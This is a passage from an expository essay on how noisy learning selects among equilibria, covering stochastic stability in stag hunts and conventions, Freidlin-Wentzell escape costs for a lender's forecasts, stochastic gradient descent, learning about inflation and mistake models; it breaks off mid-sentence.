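There are nine trees, three for each convention. The trees with the least resistance for joint ownership lead from one kind of sole ownership to the other and from there to joint ownership, with a total resistance of 4 + 6 = 10. Every tree for either kind of sole ownership has a resistance of at least 9 + 4 = 13. Joint ownership is therefore stochastically stable, even though all three conventions give a couple the same total payoff of 6. Young's explanation is that a convention with a very dissatisfied group is easy to overturn, because a few shocks are enough to make that group try something else.

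A computer can find the stable states in a time that grows with the cube of the number of states. But without the condition on powers of ε, there may be no stable state. In an example from Betz and Le Roux, the process leaves one state with probability ε² and the other with probability ε raised to the power 2 + cos(1/ε). As ε shrinks, this exponent keeps swinging between 1 and 3, so the state where the process spends nearly all its time keeps changing.

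### Radius and coradius

Trees identify the selected equilibrium but don't show how long the process takes to reach it. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, introduced a test that does both. The test uses two numbers, defined here as in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Norman, 2003). The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that can move the process out of that equilibrium's basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the equilibrium from the state that requires the most.

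If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one, and the expected wait to reach it from anywhere else grows no faster than 1/ε raised to the coradius. All-hare has a radius of 8 and a coradius of 3, and joint ownership has a radius of 9 and a coradius of 6, so both meet this condition.

Ellison's stronger version of the test accounts for intermediate equilibria. Suppose a population can move from convention C to B with two mistakes and from B to A with two more, while each step in the other direction takes three. The radius of A is 3 and its coradius is 4, so the simple test is inconclusive. But the four mistakes don't have to happen at once, because the population can stay at B until the next two happen together. The modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate equilibrium. The radius of B is 2, so the modified coradius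 of A is 4 − 2 = 2. Since 3 is greater than 2, the stronger test selects A. With a mistake rate of 0.01, the wait to get from C to A is on the order of 10⁴ periods, rather than the 10⁸ that four simultaneous mistakes would require.

An equilibrium can fail this test and still be stochastically stable. Betz and Le Roux quote Ellison's own statement that his method is "not universally applicable". Suppose moving from A to B takes two mistakes, from B to A one, from C to A three, and every other move five. The tree for A with the fewest mistakes has 4, against 5 for B and 6 for C, so A is stochastically stable. Yet A fails the test, because its radius is 2 and its modified coradius is 3. The population stays longer at C than at A once it gets there, but it rarely gets there, and the test doesn't account for that.

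### Safe or good

The hunters' process selects hare because hare is the safer, or risk-dominant, equilibrium. Against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare a payoff of 3. In a large population, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the wider basin of attraction. Hunting stag is the better choice only when more than three quarters of the others hunt it, so the hare basin covers three quarters of the possible population shares, and leaving it takes more mistakes than leaving the stag basin.

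Young, and Mailath and colleagues, proved in 1993 that uniform mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium when everyone plays against everyone else. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) describes a later result by Marcin Pęski that gives a more general reason and also holds on any network of interactions. Each state has a mirror image, in which every stag hunter hunts hare and every hare hunter hunts stag. Whenever stag is the better choice, at least eight of the ten hunters are hunting it, so the mirror image has at most two stag hunters and hare is the better choice there. The reverse doesn't hold, since hare is the better choice with six stag hunters and also in the mirror image, with four. Every route from hare to stag therefore has a counterpart from stag to hare that needs no more mistakes.

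The good equilibrium wins if we change the payoffs enough to reverse this comparison. Either of two changes will do it:

| Game | Stag hunters needed for stag to pay | Expected wait to leave all-hare | Expected wait to leave all-stag | Selected equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ days | 8,800 days | hare |
| Hare pays 1 instead of 3 | 3 | 8,800 days | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ days | stag |
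| A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 2.5 instead of 0 | 4 | 500,000 days | 8.6 × 10¹¹ days | stag |

The first change makes the bad equilibrium worse, and the second compensates stag hunters whose partner hunts hare. Neither improves the good equilibrium. The first is hard on hunters who start in the bad equilibrium, because they live with a payoff of 1 for 24 years on average before they escape. The compensation in the second rarely has to be paid once everyone normally hunts stag, because a stag hunter then meets a hare hunter only about once in a hundred encounters. Deposit insurance works like the second change. It makes staying with the bank less dangerous when others withdraw, and if it prevents the run, it rarely has to pay out.

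If a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing, stag is risk-dominant only if it pays more than twice as much as hare. The selected equilibrium in these games can therefore be worse than the other one, but it always pays at least half as much. This limit disappears if a failed stag hunt can cause a loss. Suppose a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter loses 100, while hare pays only 0.01. Hunting stag then makes sense only if all ten players did so the day before. A single mistake, which happens about every ten days on average, is enough to end all-stag, while leaving all-hare takes ten simultaneous mistakes. The process therefore selects all-hare, even though it pays one four-hundredth as much as all-stag.

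In a pure coordination game, where players who choose differently get nothing, the safer action is also the one with the higher payoff. *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models* (Levine and Modica, 2016) gives an example with five players and two actions, G and B. Two players who both choose G get 2 each, and two who both choose B get 1 each. In each period, one randomly chosen player reconsiders. That player usually chooses the best response to the other four, but with probability ε chooses at random.

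Moving from all-B to all-G takes two mistakes, and moving back takes three. With ε = 0.01, Levine and Modica's transition probabilities give expected waits of about 17,000 periods to reach all-G and 3.4 million to return to all-B. The players spend 199 times as long at all-G as at all-B.

The same example shows what a change of equilibrium looks like. The players may leave all-G and come back many times, but Levine and Modica prove that when they finally leave for all-B, they very probably take the route that needs the fewest mistakes. Here, the number of G players falls from five to zero without rising. It can pause at any number in between except two. With two G players left, both would rather choose B and all three B players would rather choose G, so whoever moves next will switch, moving the group toward one equilibrium or the other. The expected length of this last passage stays bounded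 however rare mistakes are, so an observer would see a very long-lived convention disappear quite suddenly.

Young proved in 1996 that in pure coordination games, learning with uniform mistakes never selects an equilibrium if another is better for every group. He also showed that the selected equilibrium comes close to maximizing the payoff of the least satisfied group, when each group's payoff is measured against its own best outcome. Uniform mistakes therefore steer play away from bad equilibria in these games in the long run. This doesn't hold in the stag hunt, because a hare hunter gets 3 even when the partner hunts stag.

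All these results assume that all mistakes are equally likely. If some mistakes are much rarer than others, the equilibrium that takes fewer mistakes to leave may last longer.

### When hunters remember

The ten hunters respond only to the previous day, so a change of equilibrium needs several mistakes at once. In Young's 1993 model, players draw on a longer record. They usually choose the best response to a random sample of recent play, but occasionally make a mistake. The state of the process is the whole record that people remember. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) recounts Young's result that, without mistakes and with small enough samples, play in a large class of games settles into a convention in which everyone has played their part of the same equilibrium "for as long as anybody can remember".

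Suppose two hunters with the original payoffs go out every day. Each remembers the other's last ten choices and forecasts the next one from a random sample of five of them. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.2 if four of the sampled choices are stag and 2.4 if three are, so a hunter hunts stag only when at least four are.

If both have always hunted stag, two mistakes by one hunter within ten days can end the convention. The other hunter's sample includes both mistakes with probability 2/9, and that hunter then hunts hare. Each hare hunt goes into the record and makes further hare hunts more likely, so both hunters can end up hunting hare without any more mistakes. Leaving the hare convention takes four mistaken stag hunts by one hunter within ten days. The other hunter's sample includes all four with probability 1/42. These sampling probabilities don't depend on the mistake rate, so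 the resistance is 2 for leaving stag and 4 for leaving hare, and the process again selects hare.

The process selects a belief together with an action. In the hare convention the record contains only hares, so every sample produces a forecast of hare. Both hunters then hunt hare, which confirms the forecast and adds two more hares to the record. A hunter can't go on expecting hare while the other keeps hunting stag, because the stags would fill the record and change the forecast. Likewise, they can't both go on expecting stag while hunting hare. The forecast and the behaviour therefore agree in every lasting state.

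Larger samples give the hunters more precise forecasts, but they also make both conventions more durable, because a few mistakes are less likely to change anyone's mind. If the hunters remember 100 days and sample 50, they need to see 38 stags before they hunt stag. It then takes 38 mistakes to leave the hare convention and 13 to leave the stag convention. Larger samples also make the long-run odds in favour of hare much more extreme.

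For the same reason, a brief change of belief does not last unless it leaves enough evidence behind. Suppose two hunters remember the last ten days, and someone persuades each to expect the other to hunt stag for one day. Both hunt stag and do better than usual. But each now remembers one stag and nine hares, and no sample of five from that record contains four stags, so both go back to hunting hare the next day. Ten days later, the successful hunt has dropped out of the record. If one hunter hunted stag for four days in a row, the other might join in, and the new record could then keep both hunting stag.

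## Constant step sizes and the cost of escape

The hunters could count the mistakes needed to change a convention because each of them made one of two choices. A lender's forecast moves by small amounts, and no single default is a mistake. Suppose the lender updates after every loan with a constant step size η:

new forecast = p + η(y − p),

where y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. Bad luck can then carry the forecast from 0.1 across the border at 0.4 at any time. In the 1970s the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out how rare such crossings are. Their measure is the quasi-potential, the least cost at which noise can push a system from one state to another, and it takes over the role that resistance played for the hunters.

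### Climbing against the drift

How unlikely a crossing is depends on both the drift, F(p) = f(p) − p, and the variance of a single outcome, s(p) = f(p)(1 − f(p)). If each loan counts as η units of time, the forecast moves at speed F when there is no noise.

For the forecast to move at some other speed v during a short time dt, the outcomes of dt/η loans must exceed their expected average by v − F. If we treat the total of many loans as normally distributed, which is called the diffusion approximation, the probability of this is roughly

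exp(−(v − F)² dt / (2sη)).

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole path gives exp(−S/η), where S is the cost of the path:

S = ∫ (v − F)²/(2s) dt.

The quasi-potential is the smallest S among all paths between two points. In one dimension there is a short way to find it. Because (v − F)² = (v + F)² − 4vF, and v dt is the distance dp that the forecast covers,

S = ∫ (v + F)²/(2s) dt − ∫ 2F/s dp.

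The second integral depends only on where the path starts and ends. The first is never negative, and it is zero when v = −F. The cheapest way to climb is therefore to go up exactly as fast as the drift would bring the forecast down, and the cost of getting from an equilibrium to the border is

C = ∫ 2|F|/s dp.

The noise only has to push the forecast as far as the border, because the drift carries it the rest of the way. The expected time before the forecast crosses grows like exp(C/η) as the step size η shrinks.

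The formula also gives the most likely escape path. At a forecast of 0.2, 18.6% of borrowers normally default, which pulls the forecast down. On the escape path, 21.4% default, which pushes it up. With η = 0.01, the forecast takes about 1,700 loans to climb from 0.15 to 0.35, and about 450 of those borrowers default, compared with an expected 410. To someone watching the loans come in, this would look like a long period of somewhat high defaults rather than a crisis.

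### The lender prefers the bad equilibrium

For the lender, |F| is the absolute value of (p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(0.9 − p). Integrating numerically gives a cost of about 0.035 for leaving 0.1 and about 0.123 for leaving 0.9. The noise has the same variance at both equilibria, but leaving 0.9 has the higher cost because the distance to 0.4 is 0.5 instead of 0.3 and the opposing drift is up to two and a half times as strong.

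At η = 0.01, the exponential factors are about 34 for leaving the good equilibrium and 220,000 for leaving the bad one. The diffusion approximation also supplies the constant in front of each exponential, which we need to convert these factors into waiting times. On average, the lender makes about 190,000 loans before it moves from 0.1 to 0.9, and about 900 million before it moves back. In the long run it spends roughly 5,000 times as long at the bad equilibrium as at the good one, so it falls far short of robust avoidance.

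The diffusion approximation is slightly off because it treats loan outcomes as normally distributed when they are binary. Repeating the calculation with binary outcomes lowers the escape costs to about 0.034 and 0.117. This nearly halves the longer escape time at η = 0.01 but doesn't change which equilibrium is selected.

With η = 0.001, the factors become 2 × 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10⁵³. Even leaving the good equilibrium now takes about 10²⁰ loans, so for any real bank the starting point determines which equilibrium it stays near. The long-run distribution favors 0.9 far more strongly than before, but no bank will make enough loans to observe this. With η = 0.05, the factors are about 2 and 12, so escapes are no longer rare and the theory is of little use for describing them. A larger η speeds up selection but also makes the forecast noisier. Near 0.1, the forecast has a standard deviation of about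 1.4 percentage points at η = 0.001 and 4.3 at η = 0.01.

Batching has the same effect as taking smaller steps. If the lender updates on the average outcome of m loans, the variance falls by a factor of m and the exponent becomes mC/η. Ten loans per update at η = 0.01 therefore give the same exponents as η = 0.001.

For the second group of borrowers, with the mirror-image response function, the cost of escape is 0.035 from 0.9 and 0.123 from 0.1, so the same noise selects the good equilibrium. If the border were at 0.5, the two costs would be equal.

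### Where gradient descent spends its time

The lender's rule is a simple case of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of data and moves the model's parameters a small step downhill. For a loss of (y − p)²/2, the slope is p − y, and a step of size η gives the lender's update. In ordinary training, however, the data do not depend on the model, so the drift always points downhill on one fixed loss.

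Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, argued that stochastic gradient descent with small steps spends most of its time where the quasi-potential is lowest, which may not be where the loss is lowest. They modelled the method as a diffusion, but the usual guarantees for that approximation cover only a fixed length of time, and escapes take exponentially long. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, avoided this problem by working with the discrete steps directly.

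They proved that the long-run share of time near a group of critical points (points where the slope is zero) is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η). The energy E is the smallest total quasi-potential of any tree of transitions leading to that group. The calculation is the same as for the marriage conventions, with quasi-potentials in place of mistakes. Physicists use the same formula for a system at temperature η. For each peak or saddle point, there is some local minimum where the method spends exponentially more time.

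If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy of a minimum is 2/σ² times its loss, up to a constant, so the method favours the lowest minimum. Otherwise, it may favour a higher one. Suppose two valleys have floors 3 and 2 below the ridge between them, and the noise has variance 2 in the deep valley and 1 in the shallow one. The energy barrier to leaving is 2 × 3/2 = 3 for the deep valley and 2 × 2/1 = 4 for the shallow one. At η = 0.1, the method favours the shallow valley by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

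This matters for neural networks because earlier experiments found that the noise tends to grow in proportion to the loss. Azizian and colleagues show that, in that case, a valley's depth affects how often learning visits it only through the logarithm of the loss, and its flatness matters more. The most visited valley can therefore be a flat one that isn't the deepest.

In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove upper and lower bounds on the expected time the method takes to reach the global minimum. The bounds agree to leading order and show that this time grows like exp(E/η), where this E depends on the starting point and on every local minimum that could trap the method along the way. If there are no local minima other than the global one, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially.

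A trap can slow the method even if it doesn't lie between the start and the goal. In their example, the method starts in the middle of a row of three valleys, with the lowest on the left and another deep one on the right. Some runs go straight to the lowest valley. Others fall into the right-hand valley first, and the time they take to escape dominates the average. The researchers ran the method 500 times at each of several step sizes. The average times grew at close to the predicted rate, and the runs formed two clusters that roughly matched the direct route and the detour.

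An average like this can be a poor guide to a typical run. Suppose the barrier to leaving the middle valley is 2 on the left and 2.5 on the right, and the barrier to getting back out of the right-hand valley is 3. At η = 0.1, fewer than one run in a hundred goes right before it goes left. But those runs then wait about e³⁰ steps, while the others wait about e²⁰, so the rare runs raise the overall average to about e²⁵.

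### Drift without a landscape

With a single forecast, adding up −F from left to right always gives a landscape whose downhill slope is the drift. With two or more parameters, there may be no such landscape, because a performative learner follows the slope of its loss on the current data while those data shift in response. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) gives a simple case. If the deployed parameters θ produce data centred on Aθ and the loss is half the squared distance to the data, the drift is (A − I)θ, where I is the identity matrix. This is the slope of some function only if A is symmetric, meaning that any two parameters affect each other's data equally.

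Influence between people is rarely that even. Suppose a lender makes separate forecasts for parents and for their grown children, with errors x₁ for the children and x₂ for the parents, both measured from an equilibrium. When the forecast for parents is a point too high, their interest payments rise, they can help their children less, and the children's default rate goes up by a point. The children's loans don't affect the parents. The drifts are then

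- children: −x₁ + x₂
- parents: −x₂

Parents' errors push the children's forecast, but nothing pushes back, so no landscape has these slopes.

The quasi-potential is still the least cost over all paths, but following the drift exactly in reverse no longer gives it. If both forecasts have independent noise of equal variance, the parents' influence lowers by a third the cost of pushing the children's forecast a given distance. Along the least-cost path, the error in the parents' forecast is at first twice as large as the error in the children's, but only a third as large by the time the children's forecast has gone its full distance. The return follows a different path, on which the parents' error dies out first.

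When the drift is not the slope of a function, comparing heights no longer identifies the selected equilibrium. Azizian and colleagues show that the equilibrium with the lowest loss is selected under uniform Gaussian noise by pairing each uphill path with its downhill reverse, which works only if the drift is a slope. Otherwise, finding the selected equilibrium requires the least-action path between every pair of attracting states, some of which may be cycles. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory covers such systems, but a developer would need to know the drift and the noise throughout the region between the equilibria, including at models that nobody has deployed.

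### How gradient noise enters the error bound

Li and Wai ask only whether the same kind of learner comes close to any resting state. They allow the loss to be non-convex, as it is for neural networks, so retraining may have no unique best model. They look for a model at which the average slope of the loss is nearly zero on the data the model itself produces.

The proof measures progress by the expected loss on data from the current deployment. Each step lowers this loss, apart from an error due to noise. Deploying the updated model then shifts the data, which can undo some of the progress. The amount undone is at most proportional to the sensitivity ε times the length of the step. Noise makes steps longer without making them more useful, so it increases the amount undone.

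After T steps of size 1/√T, the expected squared slope at a randomly chosen step is at most

(a constant)/√T + 4Kε(σ₀ + (1 + σ₁²)Kε).

Here K limits how strongly a shift in the data can change the loss, σ₀ is the size of the gradient noise when the slope is zero, and σ₁ describes how the noise grows with the slope. Only the first term disappears with more training. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ₁ = 0, the second term is 0.44 if σ₀ = 1 and 0.04 if there is no noise. Batches of 100, which cut σ₀ to 0.1, would reduce it to 0.08. Lazy deployment also helps, and with enough updates between deployments it nearly removes the part of the bound that grows with σ₀.

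This result has no threshold like ρ < 1 because Li and Wai assume that the loss either is bounded or can't change too fast as the data move. Squared error on an unlimited range meets neither condition. In simulations with 800 data points and a million steps, the squared slope fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the data reacted more strongly. A neural network trained to detect spam, with senders who adapted their messages to it, also came close to a resting state, but the strength of the adaptation seemed to make little difference. Li and Wai suspect that this is due to how they modelled the senders.

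The bound is very weak for the selection problem. The lender's average slope is −F(p), and its square is at most 0.0013 for every forecast from 0 to 0.9. By this measure the lender is almost at rest anywhere in that range, including halfway between two equilibria. The bound does not distinguish between 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so a learner could satisfy it while spending nearly all its time at the bad equilibrium.

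### Beliefs about inflation that keep escaping

Economists have studied constant step sizes, which they call constant gains, in a model where a government learns about inflation. Thomas Sargent set out the model in a 1999 book, building on simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung. The government chooses an inflation target, and actual inflation differs from the target by a random error. The government dislikes inflation and unemployment equally. Unemployment averages 5% at any inflation rate the public expects, and each percentage point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point.

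The government doesn't know that expectations matter. It fits a line, known as a Phillips curve, through past data on inflation and unemployment and picks the best point on it. Suppose it always aims for 5% inflation. Its random errors in hitting that target surprise the public, so in its data unemployment falls by a point whenever inflation rises by one, and it estimates that unemployment is 10 minus inflation. If it minimises the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment, the best choice on that line is 5% inflation, which it already aims for. At zero inflation, unemployment would still be 5%, but the government expects 10%. The belief that unemployment is 10 minus inflation is the model's only self-confirming equilibrium.

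The government settles there if its steps shrink, but with a constant gain it repeatedly cuts inflation almost to zero and then slowly lets it rise again. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) explains these escapes as the most likely of the very unlikely paths, the same kind of path that takes the lender out of a basin. The paper calls the government's situation an "experimentation trap" because the government never varies its target enough to find out that expectations matter.

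The experiment can happen by chance. Suppose that for a while, inflation happens to be above target when another shock raises unemployment, and below target when a shock reduces it. The two effects cancel, so unemployment stays near 5% while inflation varies. The government concludes that inflation reduces unemployment less than it thought and lowers its target. The public expects the lower inflation, so unemployment doesn't rise, and the new data flatten the estimated line further. This continues until the government sees almost no trade-off and aims for almost no inflation. Later, the short-run trade-off shows up again in ordinary inflation surprises, and inflation climbs back.

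*Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a lecture on the open-source economics site QuantEcon, simulates the model with a gain of 0.025. The government keeps inflation below 2% in 77% of 1,000 periods, although 5% is its only self-confirming rate. At first sight, noise seems to help, because it lets a government with a wrong model move away from 5% inflation and do better for long stretches, even without a better self-confirming rate to move to.

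It is less clear how much of this is due to the theory of rare events. In a simpler version of the model, the cost of escape is only about 0.0005. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a lecture with the same title as the 2002 paper, points out that the exponential factor is then about 1.02 at a gain of 0.02, so it hardly delays escape. The average time to first escape is 77 periods at that gain and 406 at a gain of 0.005, roughly inversely proportional to the gain. The exponential factor reaches 12 only at a gain of 0.0002. *Escape Dynamics*, which applies the diffusion approximation to the same model, also expresses reservations about where the theory applies. The government escapes so often because its cost of escape is very low, whereas the cost for the lender at 0.9 is almost 250 times as high.

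The direction of the escape is also sensitive to a detail of how the government learns. The government keeps a running estimate of how much inflation has varied and uses it to decide how strongly new data should change its beliefs. Inflation hardly varies at the equilibrium, so when the target starts to move, the estimate lags behind and each new observation has an outsized effect. With this lag, the path to low inflation takes 0.34 units of the model's time, and its mirror image, towards higher inflation, takes 8.6. When QuantEcon made the estimate adjust at once, the path to higher inflation took 1.2 units and the path to low inflation 3.9. The economy and the shocks were the same in both cases, so how quickly the estimate adjusted determined whether the most likely escape was towards lower or higher inflation.

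A model with more variables can make escape easier. When the government's regression also includes past inflation and unemployment, the median first escape at a gain of 0.002 comes after 200 periods instead of 948. The equilibrium is the same, but the government has more ways to come to believe, by chance, that inflation doesn't lower unemployment in the long run.

In other markets, escapes can benefit firms at their customers' expense. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) studies two competing firms whose pricing algorithms learn with a constant gain. The algorithms' only stable resting point is the ordinary competitive equilibrium, yet at random times both firms raise their prices towards the level a cartel would charge, without any agreement. As the gain shrinks, the time between these escapes grows exponentially.

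When several equilibria are stable, the learner moves between them, as the lender does. Cho and colleagues cite a 1993 model by George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja in which several rates of inflation are self-confirming. With a constant gain, the economy oscillates among the stable rates, and small shocks can cause large swings.

### Cooling slowly

Steps that shrink very slowly lie between a constant step size and a running average. Simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal, uses the same idea. The search accepts some uphill moves at random, but fewer as the temperature falls. If the temperature falls too fast, the search gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

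Bruce Hajek found the exact limit in 1988 for searches over finitely many states. Let d be the greatest height that the search must climb to get out of any local minimum that is not a global one, and let Tₙ be the temperature at step n. Under mild conditions, the probability of being at a global minimum tends to one exactly when

Σ exp(−d/Tₙ) = ∞.

Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the deepest trap at step n, so the condition requires these chances to add up to infinity. If Tₙ = c/log n, each term equals n^(−d/c), and the sum is infinite only if c is at least d. Temperatures that fall like a power of n, such as 1/n or 1/√n, fall too fast to meet the condition.

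For the lender, the step size acts as the temperature, and the same reasoning applies with the costs of escape in place of heights. Let ηₙ = c/log n. If c is below 0.035, the lender eventually stops switching and may settle at either equilibrium, as it does with a running average. If c is between 0.035 and 0.123, the lender is certain to leave 0.1 eventually, and after some point it stays at 0.9 forever. If c is above 0.123, it keeps switching forever, but the probability that it is at 0.1 still falls to zero.

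Slow cooling therefore leads this lender to the bad equilibrium from every starting point. An engineer who uses annealing chooses the landscape so that its lowest point is the desired solution. The lender's landscape is determined by its borrowers' reactions and the randomness of their defaults, so its lowest point need not be a good one.

The guaranteed outcome takes a very long time to occur. With c = 0.05, a lender that starts at 0.1 has about a 2% chance of having moved to 0.9 after a million loans, and roughly a one-in-three chance after a trillion.

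## How the form of the noise changes the outcome

The ten hunters ended up at the worse equilibrium because every mistake was equally likely, whatever they were hunting and however much they would lose by it. Real mistakes and experiments are rarely equally likely, because people who earn well have little reason to try something new and most people take more care when they have more to lose.

### Almost any equilibrium can win

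Suppose a hunter who intends to hunt hare makes a mistake with probability ε, but one who intends to hunt stag does so with probability only ε³. Leaving all-stag still takes three mistakes, but their probability is now about 120ε⁹, compared with 45ε⁸ for the eight mistakes needed to leave all-hare. With ε = 0.01, the hunters spend about 37 times as long at all-stag as at all-hare, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks. Bergin and Lipman found the same reversal in a similar game in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996). In that game, learning in a large population selects the better equilibrium if its mistake rate is εᵃ, with a above 3/2.

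Their more general theorem covers any learning process with finitely many states, where each state has its own mistake rate. Mistakes can affect behaviour in almost any way, as long as the process changes smoothly with the rates and can get from every state to every other when all the rates are positive. For any division of time among the equilibria, such as all of it at stag, or 30% at stag and 70% at hare, some choice of mistake rates, all shrinking to zero, produces that division in the limit.

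With two equilibria, all-stag and all-hare, if mistakes happened everywhere except at one of them, the hunters would eventually reach that equilibrium and stay there. Shifting mistakes gradually from one equilibrium to the other changes the division of time between them continuously, so every division in between must occur along the way. Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to extend this argument to any number of equilibria.

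Differences in mistake rates change which state is stochastically stable only if the rates shrink at different speeds. If stag hunters always erred a tenth as often as hare hunters, all-hare would still be the only stochastically stable state, because a constant factor doesn't change the powers of ε. But a constant factor can matter when the mistake rates are fixed. If hare hunters erred 1% of the time and stag hunters about 1/3,000 as often, the group would spend equal time at both equilibria.

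The risk-dominant equilibrium that Mailath and colleagues selected therefore depends on their assumption that mistakes are equally rare everywhere. Bergin and Lipman doubt that assumption if mistakes represent experiments, since players surely experiment less when they earn a lot or have long experience. They conclude that a prediction based on rare mistakes needs a theory of why people make them.

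### When costly mistakes are rarer

Lawrence Blume studied one such theory, in which players choose an action more often the higher its payoff, so they make larger mistakes less often. In the best-known rule of this kind, logit choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(payoff/T), where T measures the noise. A mistake that lowers the payoff by c then has a probability of roughly exp(−c/T).

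A hunter who mistakenly goes after stag at all-hare loses 3, while one who mistakenly goes after hare at all-stag loses 1. The eight mistakes that end all-hare on a single day therefore lose the hunters 24 in total, and the three that end all-stag lose them 3. Spreading the mistakes over two days lowers these totals slightly, to 22.6 and 2.6. All-hare was already harder to leave than all-stag, and logit choice widens the gap.

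Players might also decide how careful to be, as van Damme and Weibull assumed in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (2000). In their model, keeping the mistake probability down to ε costs a player δ × v(ε), where v grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so nobody eliminates mistakes completely. For example, take v(ε) = ε − ln ε and suppose that a slip always means hunting the other animal. A hunter who would lose c by a slip then does best to choose

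ε = δ/(δ + c).

With δ = 0.01, hunters err 0.33% of the time at all-hare and 0.99% at all-stag. However easy it becomes to take care, the error rate at all-hare never falls much below a third of the rate at all-stag. Because the two rates shrink at the same speed, the original count of eight mistakes against three still determines the outcome, which is all-hare.

Logit choice and chosen care agree here because, in a symmetric two-action game, a player always loses more by a mistake at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Let a be the payoff when both players choose A and d the payoff when both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets b and the other gets c. A is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d, or equivalently a − c > d − b. The left side is what a player loses by a mistake when both normally choose A, and the right side is the loss when both normally choose B. The 2002 article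 *Control costs and potential for spatial games* brings the two theories even closer by deriving logit-like rules from van Damme and Weibull's approach.

This reasoning can fail when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose two groups need to agree on a convention. Under convention A, the first group gets 5 and the second gets 1. Under B, each gets 2. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. When players respond to samples of 21 past choices and all mistakes are equally likely, leaving A takes seven mistakes and leaving B takes six, so noisy learning narrowly selects A.

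But the second group loses only 1 from a mistake at A, while every other mistake loses at least 2. Suppose mistakes that lose 1 have probability ε and all others have probability ε⁴. The most likely way to leave A is now 15 mistakes by the second group, with probability about ε¹⁵. Leaving B takes six of the rarer mistakes, with probability about ε²⁴, so learning selects B. Van Damme and Weibull exclude such cases by requiring v to keep all mistakes at comparable frequencies. They also construct a v that violates this requirement, under which learning can select either convention depending on how the cost of care goes to zero.

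Kolstad argues in *Evolution with endogenous mutations* that their result comes from the assumption that players consider what they would lose by a mistake, rather than from the effort of being careful. Bergin and Lipman had also suggested that players might respond to how much they are earning. For the hunters, these two motives have opposite effects, because they earn more when everyone hunts stag than when everyone hunts hare, but lose less by a mistake.

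### Copying whoever did best

The hunters could also learn from one another by imitating successful strategies, as players do in a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo. Van Damme and Weibull report that in that model's two-action coordination games, the long-run outcome is the equilibrium that is better for everyone, even if the other one is risk-dominant.

A simplified version shows why. The ten hunters pair off at random every day, and the next day everyone copies whoever earned the most. Suppose everyone is hunting hare. If two hunters go after stag by mistake and are paired with each other, each gets 4 while everyone else gets 3, so the whole group switches to stag. Leaving all-stag is much harder, because any two stag hunters who meet earn the most and everyone copies them. At least five hunters must go after hare by mistake on the same day, and every remaining stag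 hunter must be paired with a hare hunter.

With a 1% mistake rate, hunters who imitate leave all-hare after about 2,000 days on average and all-stag after about 300 million. They therefore spend almost all their time in the good equilibrium, all-stag, even though the payoffs and the mistake rate are the same as before. An imitator needs to see stag succeed only once to switch to it, whereas a best-responding hunter expects stag to do poorly until eight of the ten hunt it.

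### A lender whose noise is uneven

In the earlier calculation, the lender's bad equilibrium at 0.9 was harder to leave than the good one at 0.1, but this assumed that the lender makes the same number of loans whatever it forecasts. A real lender would probably make fewer loans when it expects most borrowers to default, and having fewer loans to learn from would make its data noisier.

Suppose the lender updates its forecast once a month with a step size of 0.1. It makes ten loans a month when its forecast is below 0.4 and two when it is above. The average of two loans has five times the variance of the average of ten. The escape barrier is inversely proportional to the variance, so the barrier at 0.9 falls from 0.123 to about 0.025, while the barrier at 0.1, the good equilibrium, stays at 0.035 and is now the higher of the two.

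| Loans a month above 0.4 | Average time to leave 0.9 | Average time to leave 0.1 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 million years | 1,600 years | about 5,000 times as long at 0.9 |
| 2 | 300 years | 2,500 years | about 8 times as long at 0.1 |

With a tenth of the step size, the lender would spend more than 100,000 times as long at the good equilibrium. Unlike in the hunters' case, a constant factor is enough to reverse the lender's result, because the variance of the lender's data enters the exponent directly.

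Lending even less speeds up the escape only until the lender is down to one loan a month, when each update depends on a single borrower and can't get any noisier. At one loan a year, the updates are just as noisy but come a twelfth as often, so an escape takes twelve times as long. If the lender makes no loans when its forecast is above 0.4, bad luck at the good equilibrium will eventually push the forecast past 0.4 and into a self-confirming equilibrium, where the lender gets no new data and so never leaves.

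Policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions in proportion to the rewards that follow, can also make noise fade at the extremes. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies learners that cooperate with probability x. The random part of each change in x contains the factor x(1 − x), which is about 25 times smaller at x = 0.01 than at x = 0.5. Noise is therefore less likely to move a learner away from defection when it already defects almost all the time.

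### Exploring when dissatisfied

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, design a learning rule in which players explore less the more they expect to earn. Each round of learning has four steps:

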